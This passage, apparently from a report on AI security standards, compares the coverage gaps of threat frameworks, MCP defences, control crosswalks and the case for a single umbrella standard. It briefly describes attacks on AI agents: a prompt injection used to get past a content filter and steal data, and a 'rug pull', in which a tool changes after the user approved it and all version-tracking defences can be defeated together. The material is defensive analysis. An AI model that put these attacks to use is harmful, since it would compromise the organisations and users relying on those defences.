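The frameworks' gaps probably overlap more than they would by chance. Five of the 193 threats had no more than minimal guidance in any of the 16 frameworks. As a rough check, the published scores of the top four frameworks, NIST's Risk Management Framework and the last-placed framework imply that those six would together miss about two threats if their gaps were independent. Even if each of the other ten covered only 6.2% of the list, as the last-placed framework did, the expected number missed by all 16 would be about one, not five. However, some of the five are oddities of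 the list.

Frameworks miss the same threats for several reasons. Some threats are hard for all of them to cover, with non-determinism scoring lowest on average and data leakage second lowest. Framework authors also read each other's work, and some sit on each other's review boards, so an attack that one group overlooks may never come up in another. Nguyen and colleagues add that most existing frameworks share assumptions from older software, such as that control flow is fixed and that hostile inputs can be recognised.

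A rough model shows how much differences in difficulty affect combined coverage. Suppose that half the threats on a list are easy to write guidance for and half are hard. One standard covers 90% of the easy half and 40% of the hard half, or 65% overall. Another covers 85% and 20%, or 52.5% overall. If their gaps are independent within each half, together they cover 98.5% of the easy threats and 52% of the hard ones, or about 75% overall. Combining only the overall rates, as if all threats were equally hard, would give 83%.

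Defences for the Model Context Protocol cluster in the same way. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* compares 12 defences and finds none that addresses session hijacking, so a company that used all 12 would still be exposed to it. Every available defence against a "rug pull", in which a tool's owner changes the tool after the user has approved it, relies on tracking versions, so an attacker who got past version tracking would defeat them all.

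A company choosing a second standard should therefore look for one with different strengths from the first, even if another standard scores higher. Nguyen and colleagues found that OWASP's list led in the design phase, while the Pentagon's toolkit led in development and operation. They also rated ATLAS the most comprehensive threat catalogue for attacks on models and their supply chain. Combining any two of these is likely to add more coverage than combining two lists written by the same people for the same purpose.

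### Two crosswalks

Crosswalks show where existing documents overlap. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* rates how well SP 800-53 addresses each of 243 AI controls from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. The ratings average 74.4%.

| Rating | Controls |
|---|---|
| Full (85–100%) | 37 |
| Substantial (65–84%) | 161 |
| Partial (40–64%) | 43 |
| Weak (below 40%) | 2 |

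The average is less reassuring than it looks, because NIST wrote SP 800-53 mainly for conventional computer systems and many of the Alliance's controls are conventional too. They include 21 on encryption keys and 15 on data centres, among them cabling and surveillance cameras. In application security testing, SP 800-53 covers penetration testing and vulnerability scanning, but the listed gaps are adversarial robustness, model extraction and poisoned training data, all of which concern attacks on the model itself.

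Some of the ratings may be matched to the wrong controls. The explanation beside "Agents Security Boundaries" is about training pipelines, the one beside "AI Sandboxing" is about red teaming, and the one beside "Prompt Differentiation" is about fairness testing. These three controls are among the most relevant to an email agent, so the company would have to check them itself.

*UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026), a crosswalk for transport systems, merged 154 obligations from ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act and NIST's Risk Management Framework into 12 controls. When requirements conflicted, it kept the strictest one that an organisation could carry out, or both if neither was stricter overall, as with human oversight. The 12 controls covered an average of 91.7% of the obligations in the three documents, and the number of documents needed as evidence fell from 37 to 20.

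The 13 unmatched obligations, about 8%, have little to do with attackers. They include internal audits, registration and product marking under the AI Act, and consulting the people a system affects. Butt and colleagues had also excluded 18 obligations before they started, eight from the AI Act and ten from NIST's framework. Counting those as unmatched would lower the coverage from about 92% to 82%.

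Only one of the 12 controls, "Robustness & Security", is specifically about resisting attacks. It combines the AI Act's cybersecurity paragraphs with their counterparts in the other two documents into a single line about testing against adversarial inputs and cyber threats. The crosswalk could therefore match every obligation and still contain no advice about prompt injection. Butt and colleagues say that their results do not establish readiness for an audit. They did the matching themselves, tested it on four invented deployments, and have not yet asked outside experts to check it.

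Crosswalks save work because a team that has already written a risk register for one auditor can show it to the next. But a crosswalk adds no protection that the original documents lack, so any gap they all share remains.

### The case for one umbrella standard

If organisations are going to combine documents anyway, it may make sense for somebody to do it once for everyone. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* argues that ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and OWASP's lists each cover "only slices" of the problem. Its framework has 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, plus 25 categories of harmful content and separate lists of threats to tool connections and the supply chain.

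The best argument for covering harmful content and security in one standard is that attackers combine them. An attacker might use a single prompt injection to get past a content filter and steal data. A company that used separate standards for harmful content and security might treat this as two incidents, with the evidence split between two teams.

Lower cost is another benefit, and the older standards suggest the savings could be large. One organisation that worked with Stevens and colleagues had 10% of its workforce working only on compliance. New York's team spent about four months preparing for a single tax-information inspection of a network with roughly 150 users. A company facing several such audits a year would gain a lot if one audit replaced them.

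A common standard would also make audits comparable. Cisco wants shared test suites so that buyers can compare the security of different AI systems and providers. This is hard to achieve with a crosswalk, because two auditors can agree that their requirements match and still test them differently. Elad Schulman makes much the same argument in calling for a universal standard with independent certification.

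Legal duties would be clearer too. *NIST's Software UnStandards* (Choi, 2025) describes a 2018 Ohio law that shields businesses from liability for data breaches if they have appropriate cybersecurity controls, such as those in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. A company then knows roughly what a court will expect. With a dozen competing AI documents, a lawyer can nearly always find one that the company didn't follow.

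Not all of these benefits require a single standard. Butt and colleagues nearly halved the paperwork while all three original documents stayed in force. The Ohio law gives NIST's framework as an example of what is acceptable, so a legislature could name several frameworks. Of these benefits, comparable tests most clearly require agreement, but everyone could agree on the tests and leave the rest of their standards unchanged.

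### Size and shared blind spots

An umbrella standard also needs many controls. If a merchant spent two hours a year documenting its compliance with each of the 851 controls in PCI DSS, the work would take 1,702 hours, or about one full-time employee. A bank can spare that employee, but a firm with one security engineer would have no time left for other security work. Exempting small firms from some controls would reduce the work but could leave them open to attack. The grid standards apply fewer controls to smaller power producers, and the grid expert worried that attackers could use public information to find those facilities and exploit the missing controls.

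Large documents are also hard to keep consistent. In Cisco's report, the code OB-002 means data theft in the main text but jailbreaks in the appendix, and OB-005 changes from system manipulation to persistence. These errors are easy to fix, but an auditor who relied on the codes would record the wrong attack. Cisco also leaves out attackers' detailed procedures, because they change too quickly to catalogue, and its first release does not fully map attacks to controls. Cisco concedes that some threats "have yet to surface".

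The more serious risk is that everyone who follows the standard misses the same attacks. Suppose 100 companies follow standards that each miss 10% of attack types. They might all follow one standard, or divide evenly among five whose gaps are independent. For an attack type picked at random, the two arrangements compare as follows:

| | One standard | Five standards |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of companies exposed | 10 | 10 |
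| Chance that no company is exposed | 90% | 59% |
| Chance that all 100 are exposed | 10% | 0.001% |

The average is the same, but with one standard the failures happen together. That matters for damage that spreads, such as an attack on software that all 100 companies use. Attackers also don't pick at random. An attacker who finds a gap in a single shared standard can use it against every company, but would have to find a gap in each of five standards to do the same.

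The evidence that gaps in real standards overlap weakens this objection. If all five standards missed the same attacks, the companies would gain nothing from having a choice. Diverse standards protect the companies only to the extent that the people who write them think differently, and at present those people draw on much the same sources.

An umbrella standard can also spread a mistake, as the tax rules did when they made every agency change its passwords. Its publisher can correct the mistake for everyone at once, but only if it heeds reports of the problem. Stevens and colleagues found no clear channel for reporting flaws in any of the three standards. They contacted the tax authority nine times in three months and got only automatic replies. They reached the payment-card council through a member organisation, and the council extended the next version of PCI DSS from the part of a merchant's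 network that held card data to the whole network.
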